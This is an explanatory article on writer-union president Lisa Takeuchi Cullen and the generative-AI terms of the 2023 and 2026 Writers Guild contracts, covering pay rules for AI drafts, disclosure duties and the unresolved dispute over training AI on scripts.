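# Lisa Takeuchi Cullen on the AI Protections in the 2023 Writers Guild Contract

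## Who Cullen is and what the writers asked for on AI

Lisa Takeuchi Cullen is a television writer and former journalist who was president of the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE), a labor union, from September 2023 to September 2025. Before that, as its vice president for film, television and streaming, she helped negotiate the 2023 contract between Hollywood's screenwriters and the studios. The writers struck for nearly five months to get it. The main dispute was over pay in the streaming era, but the contract also included rules on generative AI, meaning software that produces text or other content on request. Cullen was among those who explained and defended these rules in public.

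Cullen graduated from Rutgers in 1992 and spent years as a reporter at TIME magazine before turning to screenwriting, according to Rutgers' *Behind the Scenes of the Writers Strike*, an abridged podcast interview from October 2023. *Writers fighting for their fair share now have to worry about AI*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, paraphrases her as calling the change an accident. In its account, she had been an international correspondent, thought writing was her only skill, and early on wrote a pilot that CBS bought and made. By 2023 she had worked on two NBC shows, as a consulting producer on *Law & Order: SVU* and a co-executive producer on *The Endgame*.

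WGAE members elected Cullen president during the strike. She ran unopposed to succeed Michael Winship and became the first person of color and the third woman in the post, according to TheWrap's *WGA East Officially Elects Lisa Takeuchi Cullen as President*. Turnout was 13.3% of 7,166 eligible voters, according to the website of NBC's morning show Today. She served one two-year term, and Tom Fontana succeeded her, according to WGA East's *2025 WGAE Council Elections Results* (2025).

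### The guilds, the studios and their contract

The Writers Guild of America is two unions, as Cullen explained on WNYC's *The WGA Strike at One Month*, a New York radio interview of 2 June 2023. Film and television writers who live east of the Mississippi River belong to WGAE, and those who live west of it belong to the much larger Writers Guild of America West (WGAW). WGAE also represents journalists, so only about 2,000 of its more than 6,000 members, by Cullen's count, worked under the film and television contract. The two guilds jointly negotiate that contract for about 11,500 writers. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the studios and streaming services.

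The writers' contract is the Minimum Basic Agreement, or MBA. It sets minimum pay, credit rules and working terms, and individual writers may bargain for more. The argument over AI centered on a few of the contract's technical terms, because what a writer earns from a script depends partly on what material the writer started with.

*Literary material* is the writing that earns people pay and credit under the contract. The WGA East's *Screen Credits Manual* lists stories, treatments, screenplays, dialogue and outlines, among other forms. *Source material* is existing work that a script adapts, such as a novel, in which case the finished film carries a credit such as "From a Novel by". *Assigned material* is whatever a company gives a writer to work from, such as a folder of research about a real trial. A novel that the studio gives the writer is both source material and assigned material,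 but the research folder is only assigned material.

*Separated rights* are rights, derived from copyright, that the contract reserves for the writer of original material. WGA East's *Separated Rights*, a guide for members, describes them. For example, a writer who invents the story of a film may publish the script as a book, and the company must pay the writer if it makes a sequel. Someone adapting a novel usually has no such rights unless the result is a substantially new story. Even a new story may not qualify if its main character comes from material the company owns, such as a comic book.

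Last, the *rewrite fee* is the payment for revising an existing script. It is much lower than the fee for an original. Under low-budget terms that WGA East published in 2014, a producer could defer up to $45,556 for an original screenplay and up to $22,248 for a first rewrite. Those figures are old, but they show the proportion. Writers also earn less for an adaptation than for an original, though the difference is smaller. In thresholds that WGA East gives for the period to May 2025, twice the minimum for a high-budget screenplay with treatment is $331,372 if it is original and $287,344 if it is not.

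If a chatbot's draft counts as existing material, as a novel or an old script does, the studio can hire a human writer to fix it at the rewrite rate. The writer may also lose the credit and sequel payments that go with an original story.

### Three demands

Cullen described this danger on WNYC when the host, Brian Lehrer, got round to AI near the end of the interview. The writers, she said, had three asks:

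1. AI cannot write scripts.
2. AI cannot create source material, or what the industry calls IP, the intellectual property that so many scripts adapt.
3. AI cannot train on writers' material. (Training is the use of existing texts to build a model that can then generate new ones.)

The guilds' proposal would have let studios generate as many scripts as they liked without gaining any contractual advantage from them, although on the radio the first two demands sound like outright bans on the technology. John August, a screenwriter on the negotiating committee, had explained two weeks earlier in *My history with AI* (August, 2023) that AI-generated text would not count as "literary material" or "source material". The training demand concerned what companies might do with scripts they already had. August and his colleagues called this the "Nora Ephron problem", in which someone feeds Ephron's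 screenplays into a system and gets back a "new" script in her voice.

Cullen argued that the rules were needed because studios could use AI to pay screenwriters less for rewrites. A studio, she said, might have AI "spit out a very bad script", hire a screenwriter to make it decent at a much lower rate, and then claim that the original had come from a machine. "We know that they're doing it," she said, because the studios had been talking to guild members about it and trying to get them into meetings. She repeated the claim in October, telling Rutgers that the studios had been trying it before the negotiations.

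Screenwriters feared the same scheme. In *ChatGPT is the 'terrifying' subtext of the writers' strike that is reshaping Hollywood*, an Associated Press story of 5 May, Coyle (2023) reported their fear that a chatbot would produce a rough first draft and a writer would be paid less to punch it up. Some executives were open about their plans. Rob Wade, who ran Fox's entertainment business, expected AI to reach beyond scripts into "editing, all of it", according to Fortune (2023). Tom Ryan, in charge of streaming at Paramount, called it "an accelerant" and doubted that it would replace jobs. These remarks support Cullen's broader claim that studios wanted to use AI in making film and television, but the only evidence for the meetings is her word, and she named no studio, writer or project on WNYC.

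Cullen called AI "a plagiarism machine" that gobbles up writers' work, "spitting it out as something similar". The guilds' chief negotiator, Ellen Stutzman, had already told Reuters that some members called AI "plagiarism machines", in a story that Inquirer ran as *'Plagiarism machines'*. The phrase combines a complaint about what goes into a model with one about what comes out, and only the first had its own demand, the one on training. In a podcast interview during the strike's third month, Cullen also argued that AI scripts would lack diversity and fail to reflect the industry's recent progress on inclusion, according to a summary in America's Work Force Union Podcast's *Best of 2023* (2023).

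"Writers aren't Luddites," Cullen told Lehrer. She said they liked new technology and wanted to discuss how AI could be useful to everyone. A month earlier, Winship, then still WGAE's president, had similarly told the Associated Press, "We're not totally against AI." The history of the guilds' proposal shows that it reflects this position better than the slogans do.

### How AI got onto the list

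August traced the issue to a demonstration he saw in August 2021 of Sudowrite, an early AI writing tool in which his small software company then invested. In June 2022 he learned that two acquaintances were using an OpenAI model to write a screenplay, and that a producer bound by the guild contract was working with them. The scenes were bad, but nobody could tell him who the writer of record would be, and in July he began talking to guild staff about it. A committee of the WGAW board studied the question and recommended a proposal. ChatGPT had only just appeared when the proposal came up in November 2022 as an addition to the pattern of demands, the guilds' list of aims for the talks, and some members of the negotiating committee wondered whether it was too early.

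Accounts differ slightly on whether the pattern of demands included AI from the start. At a panel covered in SlashFilm's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays*, the writer Beau Willimon said that AI was not in the pattern at first, and Greg Iwinski, a WGAE member of the negotiating committee, said that members had pressed the committee about it at every meeting. But White's *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks* reproduced a list that included regulating "material produced using artificial intelligence or similar technologies". Both accounts can be true if the guilds added the item late, as August remembered.

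The studios received the demand at the first bargaining session, on 20 March 2023. Geisinger (2023) wrote in *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* that it surprised people who had expected a ban, because it allowed AI in the writing process as long as credits and residuals (payments for reuse) stayed intact. Two days later, WGA East explained the idea on Twitter. A studio could point a writer to AI-generated text just as it might point to a Wikipedia article, but the text would have no standing in guild-covered work. WGA East also wrote in the thread that "plagiarism is a feature of the AI process", but it did not ask for a limit on training. That limit was among the guild's public demands by 1 May, when WGA (2023) summarized the state of the talks in a table. The training limit, the third of Cullen's asks, was therefore the newest, at least in public, and the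 furthest from the credit and payment rules that the MBA had always handled.

John Lopez, a screenwriter in the guilds' AI working group, had worried that negotiators would drop a subject as difficult as AI when bigger issues took over. In *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here*, he recalled that he stopped worrying after he went to the picket line to start conversations about AI and met a young comedy writer whose sign read "ChatGPT doesn't have Childhood Trauma."

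### The studios' answer

On WNYC, Cullen said that the studios had rejected all the AI proposals and "refused to even negotiate on AI". She said they explained that they did not want to "preemptively deny" themselves a technology that might be useful in the future. August, who was also on the writers' side, gave a similar account, in which the studios said in the room that the technology was new and that they were not inclined to limit their future use of it.

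"Refused to even negotiate" goes too far, though. In their own table, the guilds recorded that the AMPTP had rejected the AI proposal and "countered by offering annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology". They distinguished this from several other demands in the same table, for which they wrote "Refused to make a counter". August blurred that distinction as well. Understandably, neither he nor Cullen thought much of the offer, since a yearly meeting obliges nobody to do anything and the contract would run for three years.

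The studios gave their reasons on 4 May, two days into the strike, in AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They wrote that AI raised hard creative and legal questions and needed "a lot more discussion, which we've committed to doing". They said that writers themselves wanted to use AI without changing how credits work, and that this was awkward because AI material could not be copyrighted. They also argued that the existing contract gave some protection because its definition of a writer excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material, so AI output could not earn a writing credit.

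That last point was fair, but it did not address Cullen's example, in which the studio asks to pay the human writer less and never seeks a credit for the machine. The old definition may even have made the lower pay easier to justify, because the *Screen Credits Manual* treats material written outside the guild's jurisdiction as source material, which arguably includes a chatbot's draft. The AMPTP's statement offered nothing on training.

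### From strike to ratification

The studios' position moved over the summer. The AMPTP made a new offer on 11 August and publicized it eleven days later, calling its terms on generative AI unprecedented (AMPTP, 2023). In a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*, the companies confirmed that generative AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer", and that its output would not be literary material. Del Barco (2023) reported for NPR that the studios had also proposed that this output would not be source material. A revised AI proposal followed on 17 August. By 8 September the AMPTP (2023) was saying that the two sides were close on AI and that its offer protected writers' pay, credit and separated rights. It complained that the guilds had not replied when it asked them to identify any remaining gaps. Its list of guarantees did not include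 any on training.

The guilds and the AMPTP reached a tentative deal on Sunday 24 September. Two days later, the WGAW board and the WGAE council voted unanimously to recommend it and to end the strike in the early hours of 27 September (WGA, *Negotiations Update*, 2023). The strike had lasted 148 days. WGA (2023) estimated that the whole contract was worth $233 million a year to writers, compared with the $429 million they had sought and the $86 million the AMPTP had offered before the strike. The contract prevented AI-written text from counting as literary, source or assigned material, but left the dispute over AI training unresolved.

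Members voted from 2 to 9 October and approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90, or 99% in favor. Its term was 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. The presidents of the two guilds, Meredith Stiehm of the West and Cullen of the East, announced the result in Stiehm and Cullen (2023), *2023 MBA Ratified*. Cullen had been in office for a few weeks.

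## What the 2023 contract says about AI scripts, AI tools and disclosure

In October 2023, a few weeks after the strike ended, Cullen told Rutgers the new contract had established that "a writer has to be a human". She said the idea made people laugh, but the guilds had needed to get it in writing. She also said the scheme to pay writers the rewrite rate for fixing an AI draft "cannot happen now".

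Cullen was right about the fee. A studio may still generate a script with AI and hand it to a screenwriter, and the contract doesn't require every script to have a human author. But the studio cannot pay or credit the screenwriter as though someone else had already written the script.

### Why an AI draft cannot lower the fee

The guilds and the studios added the AI rules to the MBA as Article 72, through the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2023 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2023). The article defines generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them, with ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples. It distinguishes this from "traditional AI", such as visual effects software. Neither kind of AI is a person, so neither is a "writer", and nothing either writes is literary material under this contract or any earlier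 one.

That alone would not have protected writers' pay, because a studio could still have argued that a chatbot's draft was assigned material. Article 72 therefore has separate rules for when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text to base a script on. The company must disclose that the text came from AI. The text is not assigned material, so it cannot reduce the writer's pay, and it is not source material, so it cannot affect the writer's credit. The company also cannot use it to deny the writer separated rights.

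The studios had conceded the point about pay by August. The offer AMPTP (2023) made public that month included the example of a writer who would receive more than a rewriter's pay for rewriting an AI-generated screenplay.

### What the writer earns

In the memorandum's example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and nothing else, and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the additional sum due when a writer has no assigned material.

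The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* lists the amounts. For a film costing $5 million or more, in the period to 1 May 2024, the screenplay minimum was $95,951 and the additional sum was $21,328. The total, $117,279, equals the minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment. The minimum for a rewrite was $42,653, so under Article 72 Writer A earns at least $74,626 more than the rewrite rate.

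The difference is a little smaller than it looks, because the larger fee covers two drafts. The installment for the first draft alone was $85,307, still twice the rewrite fee. Being treated as the first writer may also bring more work, because a company that hires someone to write a first draft for no more than double the minimum must also hire that person for a rewrite. The memorandum does not mention this rule in its example, but it seems to apply.

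As a second example, if a television company wants a script based on an AI-generated story, the writer must receive the minimum for both story and script. The table compares the minimums for the same period.

| What the company hands over | Minimum if the AI text counted | Minimum under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI screenplay, film costing $5 million or more | $42,653 | $117,279 |
| AI screenplay, film costing less than $5 million | $27,978 | $57,289 |
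| AI story, one-hour network prime-time episode | $28,858 | $43,862 |

Once Writer A has finished, the ordinary rules apply again. If the company hires Writer B to revise A's script, B can receive the normal rewrite minimum, and the guild counts A's script when it works out B's credit and rights. Writer A, as the first human on the project, has the position that the author of an original script would have had.

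### Published AI text, and scripts with no writer

The protections for pay, credit and separated rights cover only AI text that nobody has "previously published or exploited". If someone self-publishes a novel written by a chatbot and a studio buys the film rights, Article 72 would not stop the studio from treating the novel as source material, like any other book. The screenwriter's minimum could then be $95,951 instead of $117,279, and the screenwriter would usually have no separated rights.

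This could have been an easy way around the rules, since putting a story online costs almost nothing. The companies therefore promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". That should cover a studio that posts its chatbot's story online and assigns it to a writer the next day. The promise would be harder to enforce against a studio with another plausible reason for publishing, because the guild would have to show what the studio intended. It also binds only the companies, so it does not cover an outside publisher acting on its own.

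The larger gap concerns scripts that no writer works on. The guilds demanded that AI not write scripts, and the contract meets that demand only by defining whatever AI writes as not literary material. A studio that films an AI script without hiring a writer breaks no rule in Article 72 and has no writer to pay or credit.

Cullen's summary is most likely to mislead readers about whether a film needs a writer. Under the contract, a machine cannot be a writer, but a studio can still make a film without one. The deterrents are mostly outside Article 72. Studios argued during the strike that AI material could not be copyrighted, and few would want to spend millions on a film whose script they might not own. They would also need a script good enough to shoot. Cullen's example assumed that the machine's draft would be terrible and that a person would have to fix it, which would trigger the pay rules.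 If AI writes better scripts, studios will have less need to hire that person.

### When writers use AI themselves

Under the 2023 contract, writers may refuse to use AI to write, but they need the company's consent to use it. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* is therefore only half right that it is "up to the writers whether and how they use generative AI". Writers must also follow the company's AI policies, such as those on privacy, security and copyright. These policies apply to scripts the company buys as well as those it commissions, so a writer who used a chatbot on an unsold screenplay may have to account for that when selling it.

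If the company consents to the use of AI, a script that includes AI text counts entirely as the writer's own literary material, with the usual pay and credit. The contract requires a writer to be human, but Article 72 sets no minimum for how much of the script that person must write. With the company's approval, a writer could have a chatbot draft most of the scenes and still be the script's only writer under the contract.

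Under the contract, a company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program such as ChatGPT to produce script material. It may still require programs that do not write, such as a plagiarism checker. The ban would not obviously help a writer whose producer sets a deadline the writer could meet only by using a chatbot, or one who loses a job to someone more enthusiastic about AI.

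### Who has to tell whom

The guilds describe the companies' duty to disclose AI material more broadly than the contract does. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members of Cullen's union, says a company must disclose whether any materials it gives them come from AI or incorporate AI text. In the contract, the duty applies only when the company also tells the writer to use the material as the basis for a script, so it might not cover a chatbot's research summary or an executive's notes on a draft. The contract's narrower wording prevails, because Writers Guild of America East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* says the memorandum controls wherever the two differ.

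A second writer on a project may also not learn that the first used AI. If Writer A used AI with the company's consent, the contract treats the script as A's own work and not as material "produced" by AI. The company then appears to have no duty to tell Writer B that A used a chatbot to help write it.

Article 72 contains no separate disclosure rule for writers, but a writer cannot get the company's consent to use AI without telling the company. The company's policies may require more detail. Writers do not have to tell their guild, though both guilds ask members to report any AI they come across at work.

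All of this depends on people volunteering information they may prefer to hide. A studio that passed off an AI screenplay as an earlier writer's draft could pay the rewrite fee and save tens of thousands of dollars. A writer who used ChatGPT without asking would also have good reason to keep quiet, because the clause that treats AI-assisted writing as the writer's own covers only use with consent. The finished pages may not reveal what either did. Software that claims to detect AI writing is a poor substitute for an admission. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), a book on AI in the creative industries, reports that students have recorded hours of their own typing to prove they wrote essays a detector had flagged.

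Article 72 has no penalties of its own. As part of the MBA, it presumably comes under the contract's grievance and arbitration procedure, in which the guild files a complaint and an arbitrator can decide it. A guild committee decides credit disputes instead, and its decision is final. The company must give the committee the writers' drafts and any source material. This could reveal a hidden AI draft, but only if the company handed it over. The guilds also kept their right under federal labor law to seek information they need to enforce the article.

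Enforcement will probably begin with a writer who notices something odd. WGAE asks members to contact its director of communications and policy if a company gives them AI material or asks them to use AI. Its AI Task Force meets monthly to study how AI affects members' work. The guide invites volunteers for the task force to write to Cullen's guild email address, so she evidently helped recruit for it.

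### What has happened since

If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses, and plans to use, AI in film and television. This was an improvement on the annual meetings about technology that the studios had offered before the strike, because the companies now have to discuss their own plans. But the meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, which may limit what members hear about them.

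In 2025, Written By, the WGAW's magazine, reported that the guild had met individually with every major studio and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with such material.

This is the best available evidence on whether studios are following the rules. It is encouraging, but it does not show that the contract stopped anything. The studios may never have used the scheme much. Cullen gave no example of it, and the 2022 case that worried August involved writers who were using AI themselves. The guild may also have missed some cases, because it depends heavily on what the studios choose to tell it. But it would have had good reason to publicize a violation, and its members had been watching for one.

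There is no publicly known grievance under Article 72 either. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Writers Guild of America West guide updated on 13 November 2026, lists the union's recent actions on AI: court briefs, letters, responses to government consultations and endorsements of bills. It lists no complaint against a studio for breaking the AI rules. That omission is weak evidence that there have been no grievances, since the list covers policy work and the guild could have settled a complaint privately.

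Less is known about how many writers use AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare claim that the share of screenwriters using it doubled from 34% before the strike to 68% in 2024, and that the contract caused the rise by making AI use legitimate. They cite no survey for either figure. Their reading list includes an article by Laper, a company that sells AI screenwriting software. Another Laper post, *AI Screenplay Editor Market Trends* (2025), states that 68% of professional screenwriters use AI, but its 34% figure is the share who preferred cloud-based editing software in 2022. Someone may have combined the two unrelated numbers, though this is only a guess.

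No survey supports the claim, so it is not evidence of how many screenwriters use AI. Even if use did increase, that would not show that the contract caused it, because chatbots were improving and spreading everywhere in the same years. Woodbridge and O'Hare also write that the guild's rules approved AI for formatting, outlining and brainstorming, but Article 72 contains no such list.

Better-documented studies are smaller and do not measure use among Writers Guild members. For Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *Nordic screenwriters seem sceptical towards AI according to the Fund's fresh survey*, Anton Breum surveyed members of the Nordic writers' guilds. Just over 40% of the more than 220 who replied used AI tools in their work. In *Understanding Screenwriters’ Practices, Attitudes, and Future Expectations in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Tang, Lan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 screenwriters, who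 commonly used AI for plot, ideas, dialogue and the text of the screenplay. Writers working under the MBA need permission to use AI this way, but neither study shows how often they ask for it.

The guild has found a new problem in pitch meetings, where writers describe a project aloud in the hope of being hired. Both Written By and the current Writers Guild of America West guide tell writers to refuse if a company asks to transcribe a pitch with AI, including on Zoom. Writers pitch without pay, and the guild has long told them not to leave written pages behind, because a company should pay for writing. A transcript would give the company a written version of the pitch without paying for it. Article 72 does not mention transcription, so the advice rests on the guild's older objection to unpaid writing.

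The 2026 contract kept the AI protections and made another change relevant to Cullen's example, though the guild lists it under improvements for film writers rather than under AI. According to the Writers Guild of America West's summary, a writer hired for a "page-one rewrite", which replaces all or nearly all of an existing script, must now receive at least $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one. A writer who replaces a disclosed AI script should not need this rule, because the fee for a first writer is more than twice as high. The new minimum could help if a studio hid where the script came from, since the writer would at least earn more than the ordinary rewrite fee of about $46,000, but it applies only if the writer's contract specifies a page-one rewrite.

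## Why the contract left AI training unsettled

The 2023 contract did not meet Cullen's third demand, that AI not be trained on writers' material, but it did not give studios permission to train AI on scripts either. The two sides left the question open, and each kept the right to argue its case later.

### What the guilds reserved

In their summary of the contract, the guilds reserve the right to assert that the MBA or other law prohibits the use of writers' material to train AI. The binding wording, paragraph F of Article 72 in WGA (2023), is more guarded. It describes the law on generative AI as "uncertain and rapidly developing" and says that "each party is reserving all rights" that the article does not expressly address. The studios can therefore still argue that training is legal, and the guilds can still dispute it.

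Paragraph F gives one example of an argument still open to writers who hold "reserved rights" under Article 16.B, the television part of the rules on separated rights. When such a writer creates an original series, the company gets the right to make the show and the writer keeps certain other uses of the material. The writer, or the guild on the writer's behalf, may claim that training AI is one of those uses and that the law does not otherwise permit it. The guilds negotiated those rights without chatbots in mind, so it is hard to say whether the claim would succeed. Film writers, and people who write single episodes of someone else's series, would probably have to rely on the general reservation instead.

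Under paragraph F, a studio can train a model on ten years of scripts from a police drama it owns without asking, paying or telling anyone. The guild must then persuade an arbitrator or a court that some other rule forbids it. If the contract banned such training, the guild could file a grievance and would only have to show that the training took place. A consent rule would force the studio to ask first, and the writers could refuse or name a price. A payment rule would let the studio go ahead but require it to pay the writers.

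In *AI and Copyright*, remarks to the US Copyright Office during the strike, August (2023) said the guilds' proposal would bar companies from training AI on guild-covered material to generate "derivative (and potentially infringing) works". The law firm McGuireWoods quoted a shorter, broader version of the demand, that covered material "can't be used to train AI". Under the narrower version, a studio could presumably still have trained a model on old scripts to estimate budgets.

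In the Associated Press article *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles*, Coyle (2023) correctly reported that the contract did not prohibit studios from training AI on scripts they own and that the guild had left the issue to the legal system. Others have misread the final clause in opposite ways. Oliver Mayer, who heads dramatic writing at the University of Southern California's drama school, thought the companies had accepted "that they cannot have writers train AI", according to LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry*. A newsletter article, *Hollywood screenwriters and studios strike a bargain on AI*, said the contract allows studios to train models on a writer's work.

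### Who owns the scripts and who trains the models

Screenwriters are in a weaker legal position than novelists. A novelist usually owns the copyright in a book and can sue a company that copies it, as John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and 15 other authors did when they sued OpenAI in September 2023. Screenwriters usually write under contracts that make the studio the copyright owner, and they have contractual rights instead, including the right to payment when a studio reuses their work.

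It is unclear whether training counts as reuse. Residuals were designed for films and episodes that are shown again, on television or a streaming service, and training a model doesn't show them to anyone. The studios also had little reason to settle the matter quickly, and according to Coyle, they would have preferred to leave AI until the 2026 negotiations.

Even a complete ban would have bound only the studios. August made this point on behalf of WGAW to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, on 4 October 2023, while members were still voting on the contract. He said that companies like Google, Facebook and OpenAI were doing most of the real work in AI, and that the guild had no contract with them (August, 2023, *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*). Cullen's complaint about a "plagiarism machine" applied at least as much to those companies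 as to the studios she was bargaining with.

August therefore asked policymakers for help, including a remedy that might not depend on who owns a script. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya had suggested that using AI to imitate a writer's style could be an unfair method of competition. August compared this to using stolen goods to undercut the seller.

John Rogers, a television writer on the WGAW board who had studied AI for the guild, told LAist that writers were in "a weird alignment with the companies" because AI developers had scraped scripts whose copyright the studios owned. The guilds want the studios to sue those developers, but they also want to stop the studios from training on the same scripts, or at least make them pay for it.

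### Is the reservation worth anything?

Paragraph F imposes no duty on the studios, so if the guild took one to arbitration over AI training, it would have to rely on a prohibition elsewhere in the MBA, mostly in rules that predate generative AI. Barry Diller, who chairs IAC and once ran Paramount, told CNBC that the writers had spent months on AI and "ended up with a paragraph that protected nothing from no one". He was nearly right about training, but he was talking about the AI terms as a whole, which include pay rules that can be worth tens of thousands of dollars to a writer.

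Rogers defended the clause as a way for the guild to intervene. He said that if a studio tried to train AI on writers' work, the guild would "pursue everything available to us under current copyright law". The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* defended the clause on the more general ground that both sides needed to reserve their rights expressly because the technology was still changing.

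Copyright law offers screenwriters less than Rogers implied, since a studio that owns a script can't infringe its own copyright, so the writers' better arguments against a studio come from their contract. The Authors Guild's defense is stronger. The writers had demanded a ban and then settled without one, and in a later dispute a studio could have cited that history as evidence that both sides understood the contract to allow training. Paragraph F makes this much harder to argue. The benefit is modest, but holding out for the ban might have meant a longer strike.

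### Letters, bills and court briefs

Cullen was president of WGAE for the first two years of the guilds' campaign on training, but the campaign's main documents were issued by the guilds and do not include her own views. In October 2023, the month after she took office, the two guilds filed a joint comment with the Copyright Office, which was studying AI. Members also sent their own comments, more than 400 by WGAW's count and more than 500 by WGAE's.

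Both guilds also endorsed the federal Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, introduced in April 2024, which would require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Writers Guild of America East (WGAE) endorsed the TRAIN Act as well, which it says would let rightsholders subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer copied their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer could show otherwise. The bill would cover people who hold separated rights, so it could help some writers who do not own the copyright in their scripts. In California, WGAW alone supported a similar disclosure bill, AB 412, in a letter to the legislator who introduced it (WGAW, 2025).

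Writers first got some of this information from a journalist, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who in November 2024 published a searchable database of film and television writing that AI companies had used for training. The guild counts more than 139,000 scripts in it, though the files were subtitles and contained only the dialogue. Rogers found 116 episodes of his two *Leverage* series there, according to a submission to the Copyright Office (WGAW, 2025).

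On 11 December 2024 the guilds wrote to the heads of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios. In a passage quoted by Written By, they urged the studios to "come off the sidelines" and stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Meredith Stiehm, the president of WGAW, said the studios owned the copyrights and "have grounds for legal action". She called them negligent in an interview reproduced by Cahier de Prépa, a French teaching site. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but over pictures of their characters, and there is no evidence that the letter prompted the lawsuit.

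The last major statement of Cullen's presidency on training came on 16 May 2025, after the Trump administration fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. The office had just released a report on AI training. In its *Statement on the Firing of Shira Perlmutter* (2025), the WGAE demanded her reinstatement and agreed with the report that training through unauthorized access to copyrighted material goes beyond fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The office was more cautious in the report, where it expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. The union's statement did not quote Cullen.

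Tom Fontana had succeeded Cullen by the time the guilds filed amicus briefs, which are arguments from outside parties, in two lawsuits. On 26 November 2025 they supported Thomson Reuters, a news and information company, against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that had used Thomson Reuters material to train AI. A federal district court had already ruled that this was not fair use. The ruling is useful to writers, but it does not decide whether training generative AI on their work is fair use, because Ross's product was a search tool and the judge noted that the case did not involve generative AI.

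The other case, *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, is closer to screenwriters' complaints. Both guilds joined two briefs supporting the newspaper, on 29 and 30 October 2026. The first, filed with the actors', directors' and musicians' unions, described the harm to members whose scripts, programs and music AI companies had used without consent. The second stressed the case's implications for other rightsholders. The dispute was evidently still unsettled, since the guilds were urging the court to side with the newspaper. The Writers Guild of America West guide, updated two weeks later, reports no final ruling in either case, though it lists the guild's filings and does not track the courts. In a letter to California legislators, WGAW (2025) had conceded that such lawsuits "are slow and have uncertain outcomes".

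WGAE has also tried a technical fix. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Cloak, whose software scrambles a document so that people can read it but most AI models cannot. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that members get it free, and non-members who register a script with the union can add it for $10. Fontana said members would no longer need to worry about AI training when they sent work to producers or agents. This seems too confident, since anyone who can read a script can retype it. Cloak also would not have kept *Leverage* out of the Atlantic's database, because subtitles come from the finished show.

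The guilds could have done all of this without paragraph F, which governs only their relations with the studios. They have not publicly used the paragraph against a studio, perhaps because they have had no occasion to. The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI* quotes an interview in which August said in March 2026 that the studios were not "ingesting our scripts to generate materials to replace us".

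### What changed in 2026

By then the guilds were asking for money rather than a ban. Their published demand was only to "expand" the AI protections, as ArcaMax reported, but August was more specific in the March interview. He accepted that the companies owned the copyrights, but argued that writers share in the proceeds whenever studios make money from their work in a new way, so there had to be "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work".

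The 2026 contract does not guarantee any such payment. It keeps the 2023 terms, including paragraph F, and adds a duty to notify the guild about certain licenses. Under the memorandum of agreement, WGA (2026), a company must give written notice if it licenses guild-covered literary material for training and the license meets all of these conditions:

- The licensee is an outside company, not an affiliate.
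- The studio receives compensation.
- The AI system is commercially available and open to the public.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

If the guild asks, the company must meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement. The company does not have to agree to anything at that meeting. It also does not have to give notice before it signs the license, so the guild may learn of a deal too late to influence the terms.

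Under this rule, a studio does not have to tell the guild if it trains its own model on its own scripts, licenses them to a sister company, gives them away, or licenses them for a private system that only its staff can use. The police drama in the earlier example could still become training data without the writers hearing about it, although the guild could ask about the studio's AI plans at one of their twice-yearly meetings.

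The guilds' summaries make the rule sound a little stronger than it is in the memorandum, which prevails where they differ, as in 2023. Writers Guild of America West tells members that companies must give notice, "including any remuneration for writers", but in the memorandum remuneration is only a subject for the later discussion. The guilds also say the rule covers finished films and shows based on writers' scripts, but the memorandum refers only to "literary material". A studio that licensed its films to the maker of a video generator might therefore argue that it had not licensed the scripts.

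Outside observers were unimpressed. The A.V. Club wrote in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) that licensing writers' work for training would become only "slightly more onerous". Italy Meets Hollywood described payment as a key demand that the union had failed to win in *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The notice rule still has some value, because the guild can't claim a share of a licensing deal it doesn't know about. The guild would also learn from the first few notices what studios are charging for scripts, if the notices include the price.

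The guilds' priority in 2026 was their health fund, which was short of money. They secured a projected $321 million in additional contributions and, in return, accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. WGA (2026) announced on 24 April that members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38% in favor. Support was lower than the 99% of 2023, and a little over half as many members voted. But the contract also raised members' health costs, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the AI terms. The contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. Unless the studios agree to reopen it, writers will have to wait until it expires for a contractual right to be paid when their work is used to train AI.

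## How the terms were offered as a model for other workers

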